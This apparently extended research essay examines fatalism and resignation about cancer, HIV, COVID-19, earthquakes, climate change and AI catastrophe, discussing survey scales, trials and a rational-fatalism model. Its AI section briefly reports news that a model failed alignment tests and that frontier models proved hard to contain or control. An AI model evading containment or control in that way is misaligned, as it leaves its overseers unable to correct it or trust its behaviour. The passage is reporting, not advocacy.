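People can agree with a fatalistic statement for several reasons. Barnett (2022), in *Changing Minds*, describes a survey of 10,362 Americans in which rural residents were more likely than others to believe that cancer is always fatal. Jakob Jensen, one of the researchers, thinks that people who can't get to a doctor "cope by saying, 'It doesn't matter'", because this is less painful than admitting they have no access to care. AACR's *In Rural Areas, a More Fatalistic View of Cancer* adds that rural residents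 felt more overloaded with information about cancer. Jensen's explanation is plausible, given that 70% of rural counties have no cancer specialist, but the survey didn't test it.

Another motive for fatalism is relief from stress. *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that trying to control something that seems uncontrollable makes people anxious, and that letting go can calm them. It cites work by Lifshin and colleagues suggesting that some people wanted to feel helpless against the virus because this reduced their anxiety and justified doing nothing. Someone who uses fatalism about cancer in this way might skip screening out of fear and mention fate only afterward. Telling them that treatment works would not address the fear.

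People can also talk fatalistically to save face. The Boston patient whose doctor blamed his missed appointments on grief and substance use may have found it easier to tell a stranger that the test was pointless than to say he had been in no state to go. He may equally have meant what he said, and we can't tell which from one interview.

People also use fate to make sense of past events. Many of the breast cancer survivors in *Fatalism and Cancer* seem to have done this without giving up on treatment. One of the statements that Lyratzopoulos and colleagues used, "If bad things happen, it is because they were meant to be", is mostly about the past. Agreeing with it might comfort a patient who keeps asking why she got cancer, and it wouldn't commit her to any view about whether chemotherapy will work.

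If people often use fatalism in these ways, their answers should change with the form of the question. Abraído-Lanza and colleagues describe a study in which only two of 94 Latinas mentioned fate when they talked about the causes of cervical cancer in their own words, but those born abroad often agreed with fatalistic statements that the researchers read to them. The statements may have reminded the women of a belief they hadn't thought to mention, or may have sounded like familiar sayings that were easy to agree with.

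In longer conversations, people often give practical reasons too. *Deconstructing Fatalism* presents two ethnographic studies of rural women, based on detailed accounts of their decisions about cancer. Poor access to health services was among the many reasons behind what other researchers might have called fatalism. Such studies often find reasons that a questionnaire leaves out, but they can't show how common each reason is.

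### News about cancer

People also hear about cancer from the news, which often reports new dangers without saying what anyone can do about them. *Does Local Television News Coverage Cultivate Fatalistic Beliefs About Cancer Prevention?* (Niederdeppe, Fowler and colleagues, 2010) compared 258 local television stories with 1,156 newspaper articles from October 2002.

| Share of cancer stories | Local television | Newspapers |
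|---|---|---|
| Mainly about a cause of cancer | 21% | 12% |
| Reported scientific research | 67% | 36% |
| Told people where to find out more | 17% | 41% |

The television stories covered smoking and obesity, but also deodorant, cell phones and solvents used in dry cleaning. Someone who watched these stories every night could easily come to think that everything causes cancer.

Niederdeppe and colleagues then analyzed a 2005 national survey. People who watched local news on more days were slightly more fatalistic, with a standardized coefficient of 0.10, while reading newspapers made no difference. The survey left out the HINTS statement about lowering your chances of getting cancer, so their fatalism score used only the statements about everything causing cancer and about too many recommendations. The result may therefore mean that television news leaves people confused without making them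 think prevention is hopeless.

The study is also cross-sectional, so it can't rule out that fatalistic people just tend to watch more local news, although it did adjust for education, health and total hours of television. Television also doesn't seem to explain why less educated people are more fatalistic. Niederdeppe and colleagues expected the link between local news and fatalism to be stronger among people with less schooling, but it wasn't.

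To study conflicting information about cancer, Chen first surveyed 1,118 adults in Singapore in three waves. People who came across more conflicting information had less confidence in prevention, and people with less confidence were more fatalistic and did less to prevent cancer. Repeated surveys give better evidence than a single survey about which came first, but something else, such as general anxiety about health, could still make people both notice contradictions and lose confidence.

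Chen then ran an experiment that randomly assigned 572 people to read either a control message or an inoculation message, which warns readers about misleading information and gives them counterarguments before they encounter it. The inoculation messages reduced fatalism, increased confidence in prevention and encouraged preventive behavior. Random assignment makes confounders such as poverty an unlikely explanation, so the experiment is good evidence that what people read can change their fatalism. It doesn't show that lower fatalism changed their behavior, because their increased confidence in prevention might explain the change on its own.

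### Trials that lowered fatalism

If fatalism deters screening, a program that reduces fatalism should get more people screened. A trial that randomly assigns people to such a program is a much stronger test than a survey, as long as the program changes little else.

Some of the earliest trials used a video called *Telling the Story ... To Live Is God's Will*. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a later nine-month program built around the video for older African Americans in the rural South. The program aimed to reduce fatalism and teach people about bowel cancer.

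In the first trial of *Telling the Story*, researchers randomly assigned senior citizen centers to show either that video or a standard American Cancer Society video about bowel cancer. The 70 participants had an average age of 75, and everyone received a free test kit. Those who watched *Telling the Story* had a larger drop in fatalism and a larger gain in knowledge. But they were no more likely to do the test, which more than 60% of people in each group completed.

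This comparison is fairly clean because both groups watched a video about the same disease and received the same kit. The result appears to count against the idea that fatalism deters screening, but the trial could have missed a large effect. With 42 people in one group and 28 in the other, the margin of error on the difference in testing rates is about 23 percentage points either way.

It would almost certainly have missed a realistic effect. If fatalism scores follow bell curves with the same spread among people who skip a test and people who take it, each standard deviation of fatalism multiplies the odds of skipping by e^g. Suppose the average g of 0.28 is entirely causal, 40% of people would normally skip the test, and a program lowers fatalism by half a standard deviation. The program would divide the odds of skipping by e^0.14, or about 1.15, which would lower the share who skip from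 40% to about 37%. A trial would need roughly 3,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and more if it assigned whole centers or churches instead of individuals.

In *Culturally targeted educational intervention to increase colorectal health awareness among African Americans*, Morgan, Fogel and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned churches and community organizations in North Carolina, with 539 participants aged 50 and over, to a 90-minute class on bowel health or to a control group. In the class group, fatalism fell and knowledge rose, and more people had a colonoscopy within three months than in the control group.

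It offers the strongest support of these trials for the idea that reducing fatalism gets people screened. But a significant result in a trial of this size probably means a difference of at least several percentage points, which is more than we would expect from a moderate fall in fatalism. Some participants may have booked a colonoscopy because they learned that people their age should have one, or because others at their church were going. Researchers could separate these effects by giving every group the same facts about screening and adding material about fatalism for only half of the groups.

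Other trials measured fatalism but not whether changes in it led to screening. Mbugua, Karanja and Oluchina (2024), in *Effectiveness of a community-based health education intervention on prostate cancer fatalism*, tested six months of home visits in Kenya. The share of men with high fatalism fell from 51% to 23.6% in the area that received the visits and rose from 58% to 73.2% in the area that didn't. Each group had only one area, so other events in either area could have affected the results. The 15-point rise among men who received no visits suggests that something else was affecting fatalism there.

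Mbugua and colleagues did not report whether more men got screened after the visits. At the start, only 29 of the 576 men had ever been screened. Of those who agreed that whoever is meant to get prostate cancer will get it, 2% had been screened, compared with 7% of those who disagreed. Since 93% of the men who disagreed had not been screened either, fatalism can't be the main reason screening was rare there.

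Thompson and colleagues showed women one of two videos about breast cancer, one with stories from survivors and one with a single narrator. Fatalism fell over six months in both groups, and the type of video made no difference. The study had no group without a video, so the fall may have come from the information in the videos or just from answering the same questions three times.

A lower average score also doesn't necessarily mean that fatalists changed their minds. *Improving Cancer Awareness and Knowledge in Johannesburg and iLembe Districts*, a South African pilot study with no control group, reports responses to two statements before and after a community education program. The last column is the remainder after subtracting those who agreed or disagreed.

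| Statement | Time | Agreed | Disagreed | Unsure or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If I get cancer, it was meant to be" | Before | 21.0% | 58.1% | 20.9% |
| | After | 18.6% | 71.4% | 10.0% |
| There is not much a person can do to lower their chances of getting cancer | Before | 19.5% | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| | After | 20.5% | 71.9% | 7.6% |

Disagreement rose by 13 to 18 points, but agreement hardly changed. Some people may have switched in each direction, but the simplest explanation is that the program persuaded people who had no firm view and didn't change the minds of most convinced fatalists. If the convinced fatalists are the people who throw away their test kits, a program like this could lower the average fatalism score a lot without getting any of them screened.

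## Can giving up be a reasonable response to a large risk?

Giving up can be reasonable if the risk is as large as the person thinks and she can't reduce it. Researchers who use fatalism scales seldom check whether she is right. They usually treat agreement with a fatalistic statement as an error that a health program should correct.

It is defensible to treat agreement as a mistake for the HINTS statement that there's not much you can do to lower your chances of getting cancer. American Cancer Society researchers estimated in 2024 that about 40% of cancers in US adults aged 30 and over were due to risk factors that people can change, with smoking the largest. In February 2026, the World Health Organization estimated the worldwide share at 37%. A smoker who agrees with the statement is wrong, and could die of cancer if the belief leads him to keep smoking.

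But these figures are averages over whole populations. A woman who has never smoked, hardly drinks, exercises and keeps a healthy weight has already done most of what would lower her risk. If she agrees there's not much she can do, she may mean there's not much *left* to do, which is roughly true. She gets the same score on the scale as a smoker who gives the same answer.

Statements about dying of cancer are harder to mark as errors, because survival varies widely between cancers. In the US, about 91% of women with breast cancer survive at least five years after diagnosis, after adjusting for deaths from other causes. For pancreatic cancer the figure is about 13%. Someone who thinks of pancreatic cancer as a death sentence is making a reasonable forecast, although surgery saves some patients whose tumors doctors find early. Most of the scales refer only to "cancer", so a respondent whose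 father died of pancreatic cancer and one whose sister recovered from breast cancer could answer differently and both be right about the disease they had in mind.

### Rational fatalism

A person who thinks a danger is extreme may have little reason to take a precaution, even one that works. Economists call this rational fatalism. *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* (Kerwin, 2022) developed the idea for HIV in Malawi, where many people greatly overestimated how easily the virus spreads.

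Suppose someone can't avoid n exposures to a virus, either because they have already happened or because she can't prevent them. Each exposure has a chance p of infecting her, so her chance of escaping all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. One more exposure makes a difference only if she would otherwise have escaped, so it adds

p(1 − p)ⁿ

to her risk. The table gives the results for ten unavoidable exposures.

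| Risk per exposure | Chance of infection from ten exposures | Risk added by one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 10% | 65.1% | 3.5 percentage points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.05 percentage points |

If she thinks the risk per exposure is 10%, avoiding the next one is worth some trouble. If she thinks it is 50%, she is almost certainly infected already or soon will be, so caution gains her practically nothing. The next exposure adds the most risk when p is 1/(n + 1), or about 9% here. A higher risk is a reason to be more careful only up to that point, after which it becomes a reason to be less careful.

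Kerwin's full model also includes the benefits of sex and the harm from infection, and it treats the number of sex acts as continuous. Its tipping point is 1 − e^(−1/N), where N is the total number of exposures. With four exposures, people should become fatalistic once they think the risk per act is above 22%.

The reasoning holds only if the outcome is all-or-nothing and incurable, and the person can't quickly find out whether it has already happened. An HIV test weakens the reasoning, because a negative result means past exposures no longer count. The model then has to rely on future exposures the person can't prevent, for example because condoms break or she can't refuse sex.

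The London smoker who thought it was too late for a lung scan reasoned similarly, but his case fits the model less well. Lung damage comes in degrees, and quitting lowers the risk of cancer even after decades of smoking. A scan could also find a tumor while surgeons can still remove it.

### Testing the idea in Malawi

Rational fatalism predicts that telling people a danger is *smaller* than they think should make the most frightened of them more careful. Kerwin tested this in 70 randomly chosen villages in southern Malawi between August and December 2012. His team interviewed 1,503 sexually active adults and found 1,292 of them again one to four months later.

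In half of the villages, chosen at random, interviewers told people that someone who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year. That is roughly 1 in 1,000 per act. In the other villages, people put the yearly risk at 91% on average. The typical respondent there thought one unprotected act with a randomly chosen attractive partner carried a 4 in 10 chance of infection. The information lowered people's estimates of the yearly risk by nearly 40 percentage points.

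On average, people who got the information had about 11% more sex in the week before the second interview, as you would expect when a danger turns out to be smaller. But among the tenth of people who had started with the highest estimates of the risk, the information reduced sex by 49%. This group also became about 25 percentage points more likely to report having had an HIV test, which makes sense if they had previously felt sure of the result.

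The experiment is good evidence that some people give up on caution because they think they are doomed, but weaker evidence for the exact model. The top tenth contained only 112 people, and Kerwin couldn't randomly assign how high their first estimates were, so something else about them might explain their reaction. For example, people in the top tenth were older than the others, although the result held after he adjusted for age and many other differences.

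The raw figures are another reason for caution. In the top tenth, weekly sex acts fell from 1.7 to 0.9 among people who got the information, but rose from 1.9 to 2.6 among those who didn't. Nearly half of the difference between these two changes therefore comes from the rise in the comparison group, which might be partly chance.

The tipping point was also higher than expected. The typical estimate was 40% per act, and people had years of sexual experience, so a large share of the sample should have been past the tipping point. Yet only people with estimates above about 80% reacted as fatalists. Kerwin suggests that people may use a cruder rule, in which a certain amount of exposure is safe and anything beyond it makes infection certain.

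Some people may also give up because they dislike uncertainty. Matthies and Toxvaerd (2022), in *Rather doomed than uncertain*, showed mathematically that when a symptomless infection is common, more risk-averse people can be *more* willing to expose themselves, because precautions leave them unsure whether they will be infected and certain infection would end that doubt. Their laboratory experiment was consistent with this.

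### COVID-19

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports a related online experiment with 3,610 people in the US and UK, run in the last week of March 2020. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that a person with the virus typically infects two others, and told another group five. Both numbers came from published research. A third group got no information.

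Before reading anything, people thought on average that each infected person would infect 28 others. Afterward, the average was 21 in the group that read "two" and 26 in the group that read "five". For each additional person they believed someone would infect, people became 0.5 percentage points *less* likely to say they would avoid meeting those at high risk. They also became about 0.3 points less likely to say they would wash their hands often, though this result was less certain.

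These effects are small. The two groups' beliefs differed by about five people, which corresponds to roughly 2.5 points in willingness to avoid people at high risk. The experiment also measured only what people said they would do. Kerwin points out that the results don't show the pattern his model predicts, in which only people with high estimates react as fatalists. But the two experiments together make it hard to dismiss the idea that exaggerating a danger can make people less careful.

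Akesson and colleagues explain their result with a model much like Kerwin's. Someone who stays at home still has a chance p of catching the virus, and socializing brings a separate chance q. Socializing therefore adds q(1 − p) to the total risk, an amount that shrinks as p grows. If a more infectious virus raises p and q equally, fatalism becomes rational only for a person who thinks she has at least a 75% chance of catching the virus if she socializes.

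In both experiments, people greatly overestimated the risk. Giving up may have been a reasonable response to what they believed, but correcting their estimates gave some of them a reason to be careful again.

### "If we stop, someone else will build it"

The same formula applies to a common argument for continuing to develop advanced AI, that stopping would achieve nothing because someone else would build it. Suppose that 11 companies are building it and that each has the same independent chance, p, of causing a catastrophe. If one company stops, the total risk falls by p(1 − p)¹⁰, as it did for someone avoiding an eleventh exposure to HIV.

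| Risk from each company | Total risk if all 11 continue | If one company stops | If all 11 halve their risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 68.6% | 65.1% | 43.1% |
| 50% | 99.95% | 99.90% | 95.8% |

When each company's risk is 50%, one company's decision to stop lowers the total by only about 0.05 percentage points. The argument looks strong here, but even this small reduction might be worth making. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, the reduction would save about 4 million lives on average. When each company's risk is 10%, stopping would lower the total by 3.5 percentage points, which is too much to dismiss.

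The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If every company uses similar methods and nobody knows how to control the resulting systems, the companies may all fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, either all of them would cause a catastrophe or none would, so one company's withdrawal would make no difference. The formula also ignores how rivals respond. They might hire the staff of the company that stopped, or feel less pressure to hurry.

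The argument fails when an action lowers the risk from every company at once. A binding agreement between governments could do this, or a safety method that all the companies adopt. In the bottom row of the table, halving every company's risk lowers the total by about 4 points, more than 80 times as much as one company's withdrawal would. An agreement strict enough to cut each company's risk from 50% to 1% would lower the total from nearly 100% to 10.5%.

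*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. In the illustration, a single company that carried a 50% risk and refused to join would keep the total risk at 50% or more, which supports the emphasis on "all". But an agreement that stopped the other ten would still cut the risk in half.

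Governments may well never sign such an agreement, or may sign it and cheat. Someone who expects this has a serious reason for doubt, but that expectation is a judgment about politics, and the fact that one company can't make much difference alone doesn't support it.

### Are fatalistic statements about AI false?

Cancer researchers can compare a respondent's answers with records of millions of patients, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

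The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four versions of the question, and the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The answers are three years old, and AI has advanced greatly since.

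Estimates also depend on who answers. People at a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before it began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, but they had chosen to attend and were asked a slightly different question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes estimates of 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in 2023 and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Both estimates were for catastrophe, which could include outcomes short of extinction.

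The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that AI's recent successes don't show that it can keep improving itself without human help. He calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. His argument is a reason to doubt that runaway growth in machine intelligence will cause a catastrophe, but AI could also do terrible harm in other ways, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon.

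Researchers may take existential risk seriously even when surveys seem to show that most of them aren't worried. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only about 3% of 3,718 answers to an open question named existential risk as the respondent's greatest worry about AI. But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day. In Field's survey of 111 experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

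Given this much disagreement, a researcher can't mark "an AI catastrophe is likely" as an error. Resignation also requires believing that no available action would help, and the experts' answers are more useful on that point.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years, first if companies and governments carried on as usual and then if they took practical precautions. The survey ran in several rounds in late 2025, and between rounds the experts could read each other's reasons and change their answers.

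The experts estimated that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, though none fell to 5% or below. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, which a very bad hurricane can cause, so these aren't estimates of the chance of extinction. Still, the experts as a group clearly thought that precautions would help.

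Recent events at AI companies give some support to both sides. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This case is some evidence against the belief that companies will release whatever they build, however badly it does in testing.

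Two months later, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. As Anthropic itself said, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

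The two reports are compatible. OpenAI's decision shows that people inside a company can stop a release, but not that they can make the next model safe or that a rival would make the same choice. The employees' doubts are evidence that the danger is serious, but they don't show that nothing can be done. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop. Both groups had an action in mind, so by the definition used here they weren't resigned.

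Hardly anyone could prevent a catastrophe alone, so a scale shouldn't treat agreement with "There is nothing *I* can do about it" as a mistake, and its items should be worded neutrally.

People with very high estimates often attach a condition to them. Klainerman cites insiders at AI companies whose figures include more than 10%, about 50%, and, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, 70%. The person who gave the 70% figure is a pessimist, but the condition implies that regulation or a slowdown could lower the risk.

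A high estimate of catastrophe therefore doesn't mean that action is useless, and can be a reason to do more. In the illustration with 11 companies, an agreement that halves every company's risk lowers the total risk by about 5 percentage points if it starts at 10.5%, and by about 25 points if it starts at 68.6%. Someone who accepts the higher figure has much more to gain from the agreement.

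## Has resignation been measured for collective threats, including AI?

Researchers have measured beliefs close to resignation about earthquakes and climate change. The main scales of attitudes to AI measure resignation only partly, because they cover whether people expect harm from AI and how they feel about it, but not whether they think anyone could prevent the harm.

Fatalistic statements are harder to interpret when the threat is collective, because a person can doubt that she could reduce the threat herself without doubting that governments could. Someone who says it's hopeless to fight climate change might mean only that giving up her own car would make no difference, which is nearly true.

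### Earthquakes

People can't prevent earthquakes, but engineers can design buildings that survive them, and households can store water and take down old brick chimneys. Psychologists have suspected since the 1980s that fatalism partly explains why so many people don't prepare. In 1986, Turner, Nigg and Paz reported that people in an earthquake-prone area who agreed with a set of fatalistic statements were significantly less prepared than others.

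McClure and Velluppillai (2013), in *The effects of news media reports on earthquake attributions and preventability judgments*, used four of those statements after the February 2011 earthquake in Canterbury, New Zealand. They randomly gave each of 75 people in the center of Wellington one of two articles made up of real newspaper extracts. The fatalistic article described general destruction and quoted a builder who thought that "no building in the world will hold up" when the ground moves like that. The informed article explained that most modern buildings had stood up well and that many older ones had collapsed.

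People who read the informed article rated the damage as more preventable (an average of 5.07 out of 7) than the other group did (3.93). But the articles made no significant difference to fatalism about earthquakes in general. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), so lower numbers mean more fatalism.

| Statement | Fatalistic article | Informed article |
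|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes will cause "widespread loss of life and property" whether or not we prepare | 2.78 | 2.97 |
| If people prepare, their preparations are "almost certain not to work" | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| There is nothing people can do, so "there is no point trying to prepare" | 4.16 | 4.32 |
| "Nothing is going to help if there were an earthquake" | 4.00 | 4.38 |

The informed group was slightly less fatalistic on all four averages. Together the gap is about 0.2 points, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, judging by the spread of the answers and the scale's alpha of 0.71. With only 75 people, the margin of error is nearly half a standard deviation either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the average link between fatalism and cancer screening.

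People came closest to agreeing with the first statement, which is hardly fatalistic, because it is about how bad the outcome will be rather than whether anything people do would change it. An engineer could agree that a big earthquake will cause widespread losses with or without preparation, and still spend her career reducing those losses.

The statements also don't specify who would be preparing, since "we" and "people" could mean households buying flashlights or a government strengthening its schools. McClure and Velluppillai suggest that the scale may mix attitudes to social change with attitudes to personal action, which could be another reason the articles didn't change readers' scores. Their informed article was mostly about building standards, and a reader who learned that building codes save lives might still think her own preparations were useless.

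Other experiments have also changed what people think about particular disasters. In four studies, *Countering fatalism* found that people saw earthquake damage as more preventable when a report made clear that the damaged building had fared worse than those around it. The earthquake alone can't explain why one building fell while its neighbors stood.

Seeing damage as preventable doesn't necessarily lead people to prepare, though. Hurnen and McClure (1997), in *The Effect of Increased Earthquake Knowledge on Perceived Preventability of Earthquake Damage*, asked residents of a Wellington suburb whether anyone could have prevented the damage and deaths in recent earthquakes, such as the one in Kobe, Japan. They tested each person's earthquake knowledge with 15 questions, then went through the correct answers with them. Among the 96 people who finished, the average preventability rating rose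 from 3.4 to 4.0 out of 5, and the rating for damage to buildings rose from 2.7 to 3.5. The study had no comparison group, and people gave their second ratings straight after hearing the answers, so we don't know whether the change lasted.

People's initial ratings had almost no correlation with the preparations they had made (−0.05 for damage in general and −0.11 for buildings). Hurnen and McClure suggest that people may see preparation as the government's job. The wording may also explain the result, since preventing the damage in Kobe was mostly up to engineers, builders and officials, while the checklist covered what respondents had done themselves. Someone could be sure that strict building codes save lives and still have no water stored at home. With about 100 people, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but a strong one is unlikely.

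Attitudes to risk may matter more for preparation. McClure et al. (1999), in *When earthquake damage is seen as preventable*, found that people who disliked taking risks had prepared more, in both a student sample and a general public sample. Locus of control correlated with how people judged or explained earthquake damage. For example, students with a stronger sense of personal control were more likely to think that people could have prevented damage to a building that had fared worse than its neighbors.

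Fatalists about earthquakes don't always expect one, either. In *The role of knowledge and fatalism in college students*, Aksa, Utaya and colleagues (2020) surveyed 210 geography education students in Aceh, Indonesia. The more fatalistic students perceived slightly less risk from earthquakes (correlation −0.22). Someone who leaves earthquakes to fate may not worry about them. She would score high on a fatalism scale without being resigned, because resignation also requires expecting the disaster. A scale for AI could likewise count people as resigned when they think the outcome is out of human hands but will probably be fine.

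### Climate change

*Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) is the largest study of fatalism about a collective threat. It used two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, and defined climate fatalism as the belief that climate change is unstoppable, combined with a sense that one can't make a difference. People who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to have changed their behavior and to be willing to pay to address it, while fatalists were less likely on both measures.

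Mayer and Smith also found that fatalism moderated the effect of perceived danger, which means that the link between danger and action depended on how fatalistic people were. A simple model of moderation is

action = a + b × danger + c × fatalism + d × danger × fatalism

Each extra point of perceived danger then changes action by b + d × fatalism. If b is positive and d is negative, perceived danger leads people to act when they think the problem is solvable, but has less effect the more fatalistic they are. With b = 0.5 and d = −0.1, an extra point of perceived danger adds 0.4 points of action for someone whose fatalism is 1 and nothing for someone whose fatalism is 5.

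This comes close to a test of resignation, because it covers people who see a danger and think nobody can stop it. But the surveys can't show whether that belief came before or after inaction, since people who have done nothing about climate change may find it comforting to decide that it was always unstoppable.

Willingness to pay is also an imperfect sign of what people believe. A woman might think that governments could stop climate change with strict laws and still refuse to pay, because her own payment would make no noticeable difference. Her refusal would look like fatalism to anyone who saw only what she was willing to pay.

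Later questionnaires include some statements about what "I" can do and others about what "we" can do. Li and Monroe (2017), in *Development and Validation of the Climate Change Hope Scale*, introduced an 11-item scale for high school students. Three of the statements in the *Climate Change Hope Scale (CCHS)* are hopeless ones:

- Climate change "is beyond my control, so I won't even bother trying" to solve the problems it causes.
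- Climate change is so complex that "we will not be able to solve problems that it causes".
- Any action the respondent could take is "too small to help" with those problems.

Only the statement about "we" is clearly fatalistic. A student who agrees that her own actions are too small may be right, and she could still think a carbon tax would work. The statement about not bothering has the same flaw as the seat belt question, because it includes the behavior a researcher would want to explain.

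The *Inventory of Climate Emotions (ICE) Questions disaggregated by Emotional Construct* is more consistent, because all four of its statements on powerlessness are about the respondent. One begins, "As an individual, I feel powerless". Another, about feeling confused over what to do, resembles the HINTS statement about too many recommendations. The inventory puts collective hope under a separate emotion, enthusiasm, which includes the statement that emerging solutions "will allow us to stop climate change". Someone who agreed with every statement on both emotions would feel powerless without being a fatalist.

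Lohani, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *From eco-consciousness to apathy*, asked 566 people about nearly 60 strategies for managing feelings about climate change and found nine factors. One, which they call doom, is the sense that the problems are too big and unavoidable, so one's own efforts are meaningless. Apathy, which includes indifference and disbelief in the science, was a separate factor. This supports the distinction between resignation and indifference. Lohani and colleagues describe doom and apathy as unhelpful for climate action, but say researchers still need to study how these ways of coping relate to behavior.

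Their definition of doom still combines a belief about the world with a belief about oneself. Most people who think a problem is unavoidable will also think their own efforts are pointless, but plenty of people hold only the second belief.

### "Can't" and "won't"

Opinion polls add another ambiguity, because people may expect failure without thinking that success is impossible. Ipsos' *Climate fatalism grips young people worldwide* reports that, in a survey of 20,000 people in 27 countries, a fifth of those under 35 said it is "too late to fix climate change". The question covers everyone's actions, not only the respondent's. But "fix" could mean undoing past warming, and someone who thinks it's too late for that may still believe that cutting emissions would prevent much worse.

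*Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) presents a newer survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. According to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), more than half of Americans see climate change as at least a moderately big problem, but only a quarter think the world is equipped to address it. Whether the world is equipped is a question about what countries can do, although the article's headline is about what they will do. People who think countries could limit the damage but won't are pessimistic about politics, and they are fatalists only if they also think nobody could change the politicians' minds or replace them.

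A German questionnaire on climate change suggests that these beliefs are largely separate. Its 12 statements come from Lamb and colleagues' 2020 list of common arguments for delaying climate action. One argument is that the necessary changes are impossible because society won't support them, and another is that it's too late to do anything except adapt. The questionnaire's developers expected these two statements to form a single measure of surrender. But among 403 people, most of them young women, the two had an alpha of only 0.3, which means a correlation of about 0.18.

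That is almost the same as the correlation of 0.19 that Vrinten and colleagues found between believing that cancer is predetermined and believing that it is too late for treatment. Random error may explain some of the weakness, since each belief was measured with only one statement. Still, a researcher who asked only about society's support would learn little about who thinks it's too late.

The developers later replaced their planned subscales with a single nine-item scale, which seemed to measure support for the status quo. People who agreed with the arguments for delay did less for the environment overall. That result doesn't isolate the effect of fatalism, because some of the arguments are optimistic, such as the claim that new technology will solve the problem.

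### A pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in Italy translated the 20-item Shen, Condit and Wright scale and gave it to 300 people recruited through social media, whose average age was 34. Factor analysis of half the sample produced four factors: luck, predetermination, pessimism and powerlessness. After the researchers removed two items, the four-factor model fitted the other half well (CFI = 0.96, RMSEA = 0.06), and the alphas ranged from 0.77 to 0.93.

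The name of the new factor, powerlessness, is debatable. Five of its six items belonged to predetermination in the original scale, and four of those are variations on the claim that someone who is *meant* to get a serious disease will get it. All five are about "someone", while the items that stayed under predetermination are about the respondent, such as "I will die when I am fated to die." The factors may therefore separate beliefs about other people from beliefs about oneself. That distinction would matter for a collective threat, because a person may think that humanity is doomed but expect to survive herself, or the other way around.

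The parts of the scale also correlated differently with other beliefs:

| Part of the scale | Optimism | Personal control over health | God's control over health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | −0.27 | −0.33 | 0.07 |
| Powerlessness | −0.30 | −0.34 | 0.10 |
| Predetermination | −0.31 | −0.11 | 0.45 |
| Pessimism | −0.38 | −0.18 | −0.02 |

Predetermination was the only part of the scale clearly linked to belief in God's control, and the only part not significantly linked to a sense of personal control. People who thought the length of their life was already fixed therefore didn't necessarily feel less in charge of their health. Neither result would be visible in a total score.

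The items are about serious disease and health in general, and none of them mention COVID-19, lockdowns or vaccines. Someone could believe that her own infection was a matter of fate and also that closing the schools would save thousands of lives. The study didn't measure mask-wearing, distancing or any other behavior, so it can't show what behavior fatalism predicted. The online experiment by Akesson and colleagues is more informative about behavior, but it gave people estimates of how infectious the virus was and didn't use a fatalism scale. The Italian results show that the scale is fairly reliable in Italian during a pandemic, but not that it measures fatalism about the pandemic.

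### Scales of attitudes to AI

Research on attitudes to AI has focused on whether people like the technology and will use it. Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)*, started with five statements: that AI will improve the respondent's life, that it will improve their work, that they will use it in the future, that it is a threat to humans, and that it is positive for humanity. After testing these on 230 adults in the UK, Grassini dropped the statement whose answers agreed least with answers to the others, then tested the remaining four on 300 adults in the US.

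None of the five statements is about whether people can influence what AI does. This omission is a little surprising, because Grassini points out that organizations and governments often introduce AI without consulting the people who have to deal with it. That is a good reason to think older measures of consumer choice don't suit AI, and also a reason to find out how much say people think they have.

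Other scales are longer or more negative. The table gives an example of a negative statement from each.

| Scale | Items | Example |
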